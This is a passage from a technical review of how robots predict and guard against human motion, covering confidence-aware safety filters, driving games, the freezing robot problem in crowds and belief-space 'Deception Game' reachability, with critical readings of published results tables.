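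The confidence update can't make up for such a narrow bound, because it lowers confidence only after much larger errors. Suppose the driver's acceleration is one standard deviation from the forecast and the turning rate is exactly as forecast. That acceleration lies outside the interval at every level of confidence. But the observation is about 20 times as probable under $\beta = 1$ as under $\beta = 0.03$, because the lower value spreads the distribution out and makes it much less dense near its centre. So the robot becomes more confident in its forecast after the driver does something it wasn't guarding against. Its confidence starts to fall only when the action is about 2.7 standard deviations from the forecast.

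## How does confidence shrink the unsafe set while the robot is moving?

Nakamura and Bansal used confidence to widen or narrow a forward set, which ignores the robot's ability to react. Tian and colleagues used confidence in the backward game. Their robot still assumes that the human will take the most harmful action available, but it determines which actions are available from a belief that it updates while driving. The human in their model also responds to the robot, whereas the walkers in the quadcopter tests headed for their goals as if alone.

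### A driver who leads or follows

Two drivers who reach a roundabout together both want to get through quickly, and neither wants to crash. A zero-sum game can't represent this, but a *general-sum* game can, because each player has their own reward and both can do well or badly. Tian and colleagues use a *Stackelberg game*, a type of general-sum game in which a leader picks a plan knowing that the follower will pick the best reply to it. A human leader drives on and expects the robot to wait, while a human follower takes the robot's plan as given and makes room if necessary.

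The human's reward combines speed, smoothness, staying close to a reference path, progress towards a goal and avoiding collisions. Tian and colleagues set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains recorded behaviour. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the robot's controls over the next two seconds, $\mathbf{d}$ the human's, and $R_H$ the human's total reward. A follower chooses with probability

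$$P(\mathbf{d} \mid x, \mathbf{u}; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u})}$$

and a leader with probability

$$P(\mathbf{d} \mid x; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u}^*(x,\mathbf{d}))}$$

where $\mathbf{u}^*(x,\mathbf{d})$ is the robot's best reply to $\mathbf{d}$. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to whole trajectories instead of single steps. A low $\beta$ now means that the human doesn't seem to be playing this game in either role.

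### From belief to unsafe set

The robot considers six hypotheses, one for each combination of two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20). At each step, it calculates how probable the human's driving was under each hypothesis, given what both cars did over the past two seconds, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then averages the six forecasts, weighted by that belief.

Infinitely many trajectories are possible, so the robot generates a finite set from simple curves for acceleration and steering. It discards every trajectory with a forecast probability of 0.001 or less. For each control, the restricted bound runs from the smallest to the largest value at any moment in any remaining trajectory.

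In the earlier braking example, the cars are closing at 10 m/s, the robot can brake at 8 m/s², and the human can accelerate towards it at up to 6 m/s². With a two-second horizon, the full worst case requires a gap of 16 m beyond the collision radius. Suppose the robot becomes confident that the human is a follower, leaving only two possible trajectories. In one, the human brakes at 3 m/s² for a second and then coasts. In the other, they brake at 1 m/s² for a second and then at 2 m/s². The bound now runs from coasting to braking at 3 m/s². The worst human within it coasts for the full two seconds, so the required gap falls to 6.25 m. The bound is looser than the forecast, because neither trajectory involves coasting all the way. Tian and colleagues accept the looser bound because it protects the robot against small differences in how people carry out a manoeuvre. A bound that changes over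 the two seconds would be tighter but would take more computation.

When the human's driving fits neither role, the belief moves to $\beta = 0.1$, the forecast becomes nearly uniform, and the bound widens towards the full worst case. The robot discards any trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less, so how well this works depends on the number of trajectories in the set. Suppose there are 100, all equally likely at low confidence, and one of them has almost no chance at high confidence. The robot discards that one once its belief in low confidence drops to 10%. With 500 trajectories, it would do so at 50%. With 1,000 or more, a robot certain that its model had failed would discard every trajectory. The bound can therefore return to the full worst case only if the set has fewer than 1,000 trajectories and includes the hardest braking, acceleration and steering the human's car can manage.

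The follower forecast describes how the human will respond to the robot's plan, but the unsafe set is computed assuming that the robot will abandon that plan and take the best avoiding action when it reaches the boundary. A human who was making room for a merging car may do something else when that car suddenly brakes, and the bound doesn't necessarily cover this.

The game takes too long to solve on the road, so Tian and colleagues computed a bank of unsafe sets for various bounds in advance, and the robot looks up the one it needs. For this to be safe, the stored bound must contain the bound the robot has just inferred, so the robot often uses a larger unsafe set than necessary. Nakamura and Bansal later avoided the bank by computing a parameter-conditioned tube. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) applies the same idea to a simulated person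 who leaves the direct path to their goal to avoid an obstacle. The robot's confidence falls, the person's forward set grows, and the robot swerves right. Both successors use forward sets, though, so they give up the advantage of the backward game.

### What the filter did in simulation

Tian and colleagues simulated a merge into a roundabout and a lane change on a highway, with 20 interactions for each kind of human. "Modelled" humans played the Stackelberg game rationally, "noisy" humans played it imperfectly, and "unmodelled" humans held their controls constant, as a distracted driver might. The robot's planner always assumed that the human would play the follower in the game, which was sometimes wrong and left errors for the filter to correct. The filter used simple switching.

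| Scenario | Human | Override rate, full worst case | Override rate, restricted bound | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

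No interaction ended in a collision under either filter. The unit of the override rate is unclear. Tian and colleagues define the rate as the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller is active, but they describe its fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations. That description would fit if the rate were a percentage of time steps, because the drop would then be 18.6 percentage points. The relative drop is 80% in either unit.

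As expected from the design, the filter intervenes much less around people who play the game, somewhat less around people who play it badly, and about as often as before around people who don't play it. The last group shows a limitation. A driver who holds the controls constant is about the easiest to predict, yet the robot guards against nearly everything that driver could physically do. Low confidence means only that this one model has failed, and the robot has no other model to try.

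Twenty interactions are also very few for a claim about safety. A filter with a 14% collision rate in such encounters would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 without a collision.

### Removing one part at a time

Tian and colleagues also tested two reduced versions in the roundabout. The first inferred the human's role but had no confidence estimate, so it always relied on the game model. Against unmodelled drivers, its override rate was only 11.3, compared with 41.7 for the complete method, but its collision rate was 25. If that is a percentage, as it presumably is, and this test also had 20 interactions, there were five collisions, compared with none for the complete method. That difference is barely significant (Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.047$), but the mechanism is fairly clear, because in the collision that Tian and colleagues illustrate, the bound had excluded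 controls that the driver was using. The complete method also earned the robot 9% more reward, because it detected the problem early and took evasive action.

The second version kept the confidence estimate but replaced the game with a model of a human who ignores the robot, as in Fisac and colleagues' work. It never collided with modelled humans, but its override rate was 24.7, about the same as the 23.3 for the full worst case. These humans kept adjusting to the robot. The model left the robot out, so their adjustments registered as erratic driving, which kept confidence low and the bound wide. The same problem arose in Bajcsy's two-quadcopter trial when the people stepped around each other.

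So a confidence estimate alone gave no benefit here. The simulated humans played exactly the game that the complete method assumes, so this was the most favourable test possible for that method. The test shows what happens if people respond to the robot and the model omits that response, but it doesn't show how much real drivers respond.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

The idea that the freezing robot problem comes from ignoring cooperation goes back to *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). People get through crowds by *joint collision avoidance*, in which everyone shifts a little to make room, and a robot that leaves this out of its forecasts finds no free path. At the time, most researchers blamed uncertainty, because a forecast of where each pedestrian will be spreads out over time until it covers all the free space. The natural remedy was a more precise forecast, but Trautman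 and Krause argued that the quality of individual forecasts has little to do with the problem.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument. Suppose the robot knows every pedestrian's future path exactly, but assumes that nothing it does will change those paths. As more people enter the same area, the robot has less space left to move through, and its best route gets worse until no route is acceptable. Uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse, because the robot then has to avoid more of the floor for each person. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a robot that doesn't expect them to part, although they would part for anyone walking towards them.

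The argument depends on keeping the paths fixed. A forecast of each person separately, however accurate, misses the gap that opens when the robot approaches. A forecast that was perfect for every route the robot might take would include that gap.

Trautman and Krause's remedy, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate forecast $p(f_i \mid z_i)$ of each path $f_i$ given the observations $z_i$, with the robot as one of the walkers. It then multiplies the forecasts by a penalty for every pair that gets too close:

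$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \prod_i p(f_i \mid z_i) \prod_{i<j} \prod_{\tau} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between walkers $i$ and $j$ at time $\tau$, $h$ sets how much room they keep, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.99$, each moment at distance $h$ multiplies the probability of that combination of paths by 0.40, and each moment at distance zero multiplies it by 0.01, so every path bends slightly in the most probable combinations. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the next step on its own path in that combination, and repeats the calculation when new observations arrive.

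Trautman considered a simpler alternative, forecasting how people will respond to each plan the robot might choose. He rejected it because the robot would assume it could make the whole crowd give way, and would become obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Tian and colleagues' follower model is this kind of forecast, and their planner always relies on it. The filter guards against that danger by also considering that the human may be leading, and by widening the bound when the human neither leads nor follows.

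### Evidence from a doorway and a cafeteria

The first evidence came from overhead video of pedestrians at a university doorway in Zurich. Trautman lists ten runs on this video, and in each one the planners got the start and goal of a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd.

| | Mean path length (pixels) | Mean closest approach (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 21 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 23 |
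| Planner without cooperation | 403 | 28 |

A person is about 13 pixels wide. The planner without cooperation was overcautious and usually went around the outside of the crowd, but it was far from frozen, since its paths were only 9% longer than the cooperative planner's. The test also favours the cooperative planner, because the recorded people had already made room for the real pedestrian and the planner only had to expect the gap. The video could not show people failing to make room for a robot. *Frozone* (2020), which proposes another remedy for freezing, makes a similar objection to early work that relied on fixed cameras or simulation.

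Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, answered part of this objection with 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. This happened in 63% of runs when the planner didn't model cooperation and 19% when it did. A third planner modelled cooperation but forecast each person's path more crudely, and 28% of its runs were unsafe. This supports the claim that modelling cooperation matters more than accurate individual forecasts.

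The cooperative planner did more of its runs when the room was fairly empty, though. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the planner without cooperation, with its failure rate at each density unchanged, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. That would make its advantage about twofold, compared with the more than threefold that Trautman and colleagues report. The same adjustment raises the third planner's unsafe share from 28% to about 42%. Trautman and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator, who stayed within a few metres of the robot, probably influenced the crowd.

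A fourth planner, the most similar to the stopping filters described earlier, moved straight towards the goal and slowed down or stopped whenever a collision looked possible. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward altogether when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. Overcaution made the planner without a cooperation model both slower and less safe, because it found no way through the middle and crept along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions.

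### Replaying real traffic

Tian and colleagues also ran their filter on 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the confidence-based unsafe set with the full worst-case set and with a third set, computed from the smallest and largest controls the human driver actually used over the next two seconds. A real robot couldn't compute this third set because doing so requires looking ahead in the recording. Their method can't produce a smaller set without leaving out something the driver did.

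The confidence-based sets were much smaller than the full worst-case sets, and fewer of the recorded interactions entered them. The sets were still larger on average than those computed with hindsight, which is reassuring, but the bound could still have been too narrow at some moments.

More surprisingly, real drivers were less cautious than even the hindsight sets would have allowed. The false alarms would therefore have continued even if the robot had known the exact range of each driver's next actions. Tian and colleagues give two reasons. First, the bound lets the human use the extreme controls at any time, so the analysis allows someone who brakes and then accelerates to accelerate throughout. Second, the human in the game still uses those controls to cause a collision. This is close to Trautman and Krause's point about perfect forecasts, since in both cases the robot doesn't account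 for the other party's willingness to help. The drivers weren't necessarily safe, though, because someone who gets through a tight merge unharmed may have been relying on the other driver to brake.

Because the recorded cars can't react, the replay shows when the filter would have stepped in but not what would have happened next. The 200 interactions come from the same dataset that Tian and colleagues used to fit the human's reward, which probably makes the model look better than it would on unfamiliar roads. The two-second horizon also keeps all the sets small, so the results don't show how the filter would perform with a longer guarantee.

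### The same comparison with robot arms

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, the closest successor to this work, for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. Each reaches for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which one the other wants. A neural network forecasts the person's movements given the robot's plan. As in Tian and colleagues' method, the smallest and largest controls in the likely forecasts set the bounds on what the person can do. Unlike that method, SLIDE also accounts for how the robot's belief will change during the encounter.

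Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with each controller. One alternative used forecasts that ignored the robot's plan, so it resembles Tian and colleagues' second reduced version.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Full worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
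| Forecast given the robot's plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Forecasting the person's motion without their response to the robot again barely improved on the full worst case, while including that response cut the time by 27%. This confirms the second ablation on a different task, with 50 times as many trials as Tian and colleagues ran per test. The differences in collisions among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The worst-case controller still collides sometimes because reinforcement learning only approximates the solution of the game.

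The person was again simulated, programmed to switch to another object when the robot seemed to be going for one of the same type. The same program generated the data used to train the forecasting network. The most recent work in this line, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), uses a simulated opponent that learned to confuse the robot about its intentions. This is a much harder test, but it still doesn't involve real people.

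## Can the robot count on what it will learn later?

Tian and colleagues' robot updates its belief as it drives, but each safety calculation uses only its current belief. The calculation applies the bound inferred from that belief for the full two seconds, as if the robot would learn nothing more in that time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this "open-loop" safety in *Deception Game* and argue that it can make a robot either too cautious or too trusting.

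Suppose a car is too close to a person in the road to stop, but can still swerve and pass 3 m away on either side. The person is about to walk left or right at 1.5 m/s and won't turn back. If they go left, the car can swerve right. But with a frozen belief, the analysis allows the person to move in either direction throughout the manoeuvre. They could start left, so that the car swerves right, then turn back and cover the 3 m in the two seconds the car takes to pass. The analysis therefore counts the state as unsafe, although a person who never turns back could not cause that collision.

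The opposite error arises when the robot has already ruled out a possibility. Suppose it ignores any type of person with a probability below 5%, and assigns a 4% probability to this person heading right. A frozen analysis then excludes rightward steps for the whole horizon. But a single movement that is 1.3 times as probable for someone heading right as for someone who isn't would raise the 4% to 5.1%, and the filter would then have to guard against the steps it had excluded. By then the robot may already be inside the larger unsafe set.

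The remedy is to add the robot's belief to the state, which becomes $z = (x, b)$. Every human action then moves the person and also changes what the robot believes. The analysis can compute which beliefs the robot might hold a second from now, and which human actions the robot would have to guard against under each.

### Forecasting the belief along with the person

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, used this idea for forecasts. Their robot doesn't know some feature $\theta$ of the person, such as which of two places they are walking to. Its belief changes according to

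$$\dot{b}(\theta) = \gamma\,\big(b^{+}(\theta) - b(\theta)\big) + k(b(\theta))$$

Here $b^{+}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the latest action, $\gamma$ is roughly the number of observations per second, and $k$ allows for people who change their minds.

A full probabilistic forecast would have to track the probability of every combination of position and belief. Bansal and colleagues simplify this by sorting actions into two groups. The forecast allows every action whose probability under the current belief is at least $\delta$, and drops the rest:

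$$\mathcal{D}(z) = \Big\{\, d \;:\; \sum_{\theta} P(d \mid x;\theta)\, b(\theta) \ge \delta \,\Big\}$$

When the person's possible actions are given as a set instead of a distribution, an ordinary reachability solver can compute every combination of position and belief that the person could bring about. In the two-goal example, each combination is described by only three numbers, two for position and one for the belief.

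The forecast depends heavily on the threshold $\delta$. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.8 in the first goal. With a high threshold, the forecast includes only steps towards that goal, and each step raises the belief in it further, so the forecast narrows. With $\delta = 0.1$, the forecast also includes steps towards the second goal, so it spreads in both directions.

In one simulation, the person walks to a third goal midway between the two that the robot knows about. Steps straight ahead fit both known goals moderately well, so each step passes the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian forecast multiplies the steps' probabilities, so it assigns a very low probability to a long run of moderately likely steps. Five steps with a probability of 0.2 each, for example, have a joint probability of about 0.0003. The robot using the Bayesian forecast collided with the person, while the robot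 using the threshold did not. Bansal and colleagues saw the same difference with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and a human participant, but they don't report how many trials they ran.

The threshold also gives some protection against a wrong starting belief. If every action with a probability of at least $\delta$ for this person also has a probability of at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief, the forecast contains every place the person can reach by such actions. Bansal and colleagues state this condition only for the starting belief, but in general it must hold throughout the forecast. A step that fits the wrong goal better lowers the belief in the right one, which can push a later action below the threshold.

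### How long the robot stays unsure

The same calculation can show how long the robot needs to watch someone before it can rely on its model of them. Bansal and colleagues' example has two kinds of walker. The first walks straight ahead with small random errors (a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees), and the second picks every heading at random. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person is the second kind, but they are actually the first. The calculation then finds how long the robot takes to become 90% sure of the correct kind.

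The answer is 3.2 seconds at best, when the person walks perfectly straight, and 11.2 seconds at worst, when they keep to a heading about 15 degrees off. That heading is the least typical behaviour that the threshold of 0.3 still allows for a purposeful walker.

For a constant heading, one can solve the belief equation by hand. Let $r$ be how many times more probable the heading is for the purposeful walker than for the random one. If people never change type, moving from 10% to 90% takes

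$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\ln 9 + \frac{\ln 81}{r-1}\right)$$

Walking dead straight gives $r \approx 25$, which makes the second term small. The 3.2 seconds then correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 0.74 per second, and 2.95 of them would remain even if the evidence were unmistakable. The best case therefore depends almost entirely on how often the robot gets observations. The worst case depends on how ambiguous the person can be, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. (At exactly 15 degrees $r$ would be about 0.8, and the robot would lose confidence. The threshold corresponds to about 13 degrees.)

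A robot that knows these times can guard against both kinds of person until the worst-case time has passed, and after that only against what its belief still supports. Each kind of person has a worst-case time, and the robot has to wait for the longer of the two. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) uses the longer time, but Bansal and colleagues' formula uses the shorter one, which looks like a mistake.

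Bajcsy and colleagues extended the analysis to general learning rules and used it to fix a planner. A robot car has to turn left at a junction without signals, and an oncoming driver may go straight or turn left. A *contingency planner* makes a single plan that avoids the driver in either case until a branching time, then a separate plan for each case. This works only if the robot has identified the driver's choice by then. The researchers compared a rule-of-thumb branching time of about a third of a second with the worst-case time the robot needs to become 90% sure.

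| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches by rule of thumb | Right | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches by rule of thumb | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches by rule of thumb | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Right | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
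| Branches at the worst-case time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. Branching too early led to collisions unless the starting belief was right. Waiting until the worst-case time to branch kept the average gap above half a metre and still got the car closer to its goal than guarding against both manoeuvres. These are averages, though, and the gaps in the last three rows have standard deviations of about 0.8 m, so the table doesn't rule out collisions in individual runs. The worst-case time also assumes that the driver is doing one of the two manoeuvres and takes only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 for that manoeuvre.

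Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated how quickly a robot using a confidence estimate like Fisac and colleagues' can detect that its model of a person is wrong. In a simulated bookshop, the robot expects a person to walk to the door. Starting from even odds, it needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that the model doesn't fit, even if the person behaves as revealingly as possible. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 m/s, the person covers between 0.5 and 1.6 m in that time. Detection is slower in a cramped corner, where every available step could also be the start of a route to the door, than in the open space near the door, where the person can walk away from it. It also takes longer if the robot starts out confident in its model.

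The solution also includes the behaviour that produces each of these times. For example, someone who wants to hide their destination for as long as possible zigzags between the two candidates.

### A game over what the robot believes

In these calculations the robot only watches. Hu and colleagues restored the robot's own actions and solved the backward game over position and belief together, calling the result the *Deception Game*.

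Each person has a hidden type $\theta$, and each type has a known set of possible actions $\mathcal{D}_\theta$. In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled standing scooter. On a map of the scene, a pedestrian can move up or down at up to 2 m/s. A Segway rider can't move up, but can move down at up to 8 m/s. Both can move sideways at up to 0.75 m/s.

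The robot guards against the actions of every type that it still considers possible, meaning every type whose probability is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(z) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta)\, \ge\, \varepsilon} \mathcal{D}_\theta(x)$$

If $F$ is the rule that gives the next position and the next belief, the value function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(x),\;\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \, \min_{d \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(z)} V\big(F(z,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

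This is the *belief-space Isaacs equation* in discrete time. The value is the smaller of the present distance from failure and the value one step later under optimal play. Hu and colleagues also require the robot to reach a target and allow for bounded errors in motion and measurement.

The failure set still depends only on physical positions, since a wrong belief harms nobody by itself, but the bound on the human's actions now varies during the game. When a type's probability drops below $\varepsilon$, the bound stops including that type's actions, and it includes them again as soon as the probability recovers. The analysis accounts for both possibilities in advance.

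The inferred bound never includes an action that none of the types could take. A state that is safe against all the types at once is therefore safe at every belief in an exact solution, by the argument from the section on growing unsafe sets. Counting on what it will learn may also let the robot treat more states as safe.

The robot can rely on the extra states only under the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that the human's next action always lies inside $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(z)$. Hu and colleagues give the example of a person who steps onto a highway. The robot starts out nearly certain that people don't cross highways, but by the time someone does, their approach to the edge should have raised the probability of crossing above $\varepsilon$. People can still do what the robot considers unlikely, so the hypothesis holds only if the robot's inference detects each danger before it arrives.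 Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the need for the hypothesis and makes the robot guard against all types again.

### Why the worst-case human misleads

A worst-case human who can use only the actions of types above the threshold has a reason to keep the dangerous types above it. They may choose an action that brings them no closer to the robot if it keeps the robot unsure of their type, because they can exploit that uncertainty later. The robot wants to resolve the uncertainty, and may make a move mainly to force the human to reveal their type.

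The Segway example shows how hiding works. Hu and colleagues' likelihood for each type is a normal distribution centred on the middle of that type's range, which is standing still for the pedestrian and moving down at 4 m/s for the rider. Someone who moves down at 2 m/s is halfway between the two. If both distributions have the same spread, that speed is equally probable for either type, so the robot's belief never changes, however long the person keeps moving at that speed.

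The same arithmetic exposes a weakness even when the human isn't trying to deceive the robot. A Segway rider coasting at 1 m/s looks more like a pedestrian. If the spread is 2 m/s, each observation multiplies the odds on "pedestrian" by about 2.7. Starting from even odds, two observations push "rider" below a threshold of 0.2. The robot now prepares only for speeds of up to 2 m/s, but the rider can accelerate to 8 m/s. None of the pedestrian's speeds fits a rider better than a pedestrian, so "rider" could never return to the bound under the inference hypothesis, which the rider breaks simply by speeding up.

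In another respect, the game is harsher than any real encounter. The human can use the actions of every type above the threshold, so they may move like a pedestrian at one moment and like a rider the next, whereas a real person is one or the other. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) studies players who do have a fixed private type, such as an intention. Even then, the informed player may mislead the other by controlling what their actions reveal.

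Most people on a road aren't hiding anything, and one alternative is to leave the human's motives out altogether. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, let chance play the part of the opponent. Their learning agent doesn't know which task it faces, and its value function is the probability, under its current belief, that it will never enter the failure set:

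$$V(z) = \max_{u}\; g(x) \sum_{o} P(o \mid z, u)\, V(z')$$

Here $g$ is 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it, $o$ is the next observation, and $z'$ is the state and belief that follow from it. As in the Deception Game, the same physical position can be safe under one belief and dangerous under another. No adversary chooses observations to mislead the agent, so it can count on learning at the rate its model predicts. But the probability is only as accurate as the starting belief, and because it is an average over tasks, it doesn't guarantee safety on each one.

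A robot can also use a separate controller to gather information. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one controller to reduce uncertainty whenever a measurement arrives, and a faster safety filter to bound the probability of entering the failure set. The Deception Game needs no separate controller, because the best strategy already includes probing whenever the information would make the robot safer.

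### Trials with an exact solution

Hu and colleagues first simplified the crossing enough to solve it on a grid. The person moved along a fixed line, and the state had five numbers, including one for the belief. They compared four policies solved on the same grid. The optimistic policy planned only for the most probable type, and the contingency policy permanently ruled out unlikely types. The robust policy guarded against both types throughout, and the fourth was the Deception Game policy with a threshold of 0.2.

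Each policy faced the same 1,000 random combinations of starting positions, starting belief and hidden type. "Modelled" humans obeyed the inference hypothesis. "Unmodelled" humans could also use the actions of any type with a probability of at least 0.05.

| Policy | Failures, modelled | Mean time, modelled | Failures, unmodelled | Mean time, unmodelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
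| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

With modelled humans, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the robust policy and about a quarter faster. It closed nearly nine tenths of the gap in time between the robust policy and the reckless one. This is the clearest evidence that anticipating future learning reduces overcaution, because the solutions are accurate and differ only in how they treat belief.

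With unmodelled humans, the speed advantage remained, but 33 of the 1,000 trials failed, only four fewer than with the contingency policy. Most of the safety gained by anticipating the belief therefore disappeared once the human could act outside the inferred bound. The robust policy still never failed, because even the unmodelled humans used actions that belonged to one of the two types. However, its bound doesn't cover the full worst case, since it excludes someone who could run down the road at 9 m/s.

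### Trials with a learned solution

It takes 18 numbers to describe the full crossing. Seven describe the motion of the car and the person, two give the probability of each type, and nine give the probability of each place the person might be heading for. That is too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks with adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a robot policy and a human policy improve by playing against each other.

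They again ran 1,000 trials for each combination of policy and simulated human. In the table, "finished" means the robot reached its target safely within 10 seconds.

| Simulated human | Optimistic: failed | Contingency: failed | Robust: failed | Robust: finished | Deception Game: failed | Deception Game: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, obeys the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 15.4% | 5.7% | 94.1% |
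| Misleading, may break the hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 15.6% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Hostile, ignores the robot's belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| Walks imperfectly to a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 45.5% | 0.5% | 99.3% |

The human in the last row is probably the closest to an ordinary person. In that row, the Deception Game policy failed in about 5 of 1,000 trials and the robust policy in 52. The robust policy also finished fewer than half of its runs.

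In one trial with a misleading human, the person switched between pedestrian and Segway movements for the first 4.4 seconds. The car then steered left, towards the upper side of the road. To block it, the person had to move up, which a Segway rider can't do. That move ruled out a rider, and a pedestrian couldn't get back down quickly, so the car turned right and passed in front.

Hu's 2026 paper turns the Deception Game into a *belief-space safety filter*. Against a misleading opponent, 94.3% of its 1,000 trials were safe and 99.8% were completed, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% for a filter that considers only physical positions. The safe rates exactly match the failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3% in the first row of the table. The completion rates match that row to within a tenth of a point if "completed" includes crashes and excludes only timeouts. So these are probably the same trials reported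 differently, and they don't count as a second confirmation. The robot finished safely and on time in 94.1% of trials with the belief-space filter and 15.4% with the position-only filter.

The comparison filter was trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so it only approximates the worst-case solution. Its failures in the larger trials therefore don't show that worst-case analysis is less safe than trusting a belief. An exact solution would never fail from inside its safe set as long as the human took only the actions it guards against. In the five-dimensional trials, where the solution was accurate, the robust policy had no failures. In the larger trials, either the network was wrong about which states were safe or some runs began in states from which no policy could guarantee safety, but the results don't show which.

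Learned filters can also be sensitive to details of training. When Wang and colleagues switched the inputs of their reinforcement-learning filter from map coordinates to measurements relative to the track, its rate of labelling unsafe states as safe fell from 1.45% to 0.22%. The 18-dimensional comparison therefore shows that the learned belief-space policy works better than this learned robust one. It is still unknown how much of the difference comes from the belief and how much from the robust game being harder to learn.

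The second row of the table shows the risk of relying on the inference hypothesis. When the misleading human could violate it, the Deception Game policy failed more than four times as often as the robust policy, though it still finished four times as many runs.

Hu and colleagues also describe a run in which the policy recovered after its hypothesis failed. The robot began with 92% of its belief on the person not crossing and 1% on each of the other eight goals, below the 5% threshold for inclusion in the bound. As the person crossed, a goal on the far side gained probability and entered the bound. The person then reversed abruptly towards a goal the robot had excluded, but the robot updated its belief in time to avoid them. From the same start, the optimistic and contingency policies collided, while the robust policy stopped and ran out of time, which Hu and colleagues identify as the freezing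 robot problem. Because this is a single run, the 36.4% failure rate is a better guide to how such encounters usually end.

The largest experiment replaced the explicit belief with Motion Transformer, a neural network trained on Waymo's recorded traffic that forecasts 64 possible paths for another car. The state had 200 numbers, and 192 of them described the forecasts. The simulated driver could depart from each forecast by up to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 0.1 radians of steering, and it learned to make small departures that shifted the network's next forecast so that the driver could intercept the robot. A planner that recomputed its path from each new forecast collided in every adversarial test that Hu and colleagues show. The Deception Game policy passed these tests by slowing down before the forecast changed, while the robust policy left the road in some of them. All of the tests were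 at one junction, and Hu and colleagues report no failure rates.

How often the hypothesis fails depends on the people the robot meets and the quality of its inference. Hu names slow inference and badly chosen action sets or thresholds as likely causes. A later batch of 20,000 simulations tested the filter for statistical certification. The simulated human was again misleading, and every run began inside the learned safe set. The human left the inferred bound in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. The failure rate in the other 19,525 runs was 0.5%.

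## What guarantee remains once some human actions are ruled out?

The contrast between 71% and 0.5% reflects what the theory covers. Hu and colleagues prove that if the human's action lies inside the inferred bound at every step, a robot that starts in the safe set and follows the optimal policy reaches its target without a failure. For a fixed restricted bound $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, the theorem is the ordinary reachability guarantee with fewer human controls in it:

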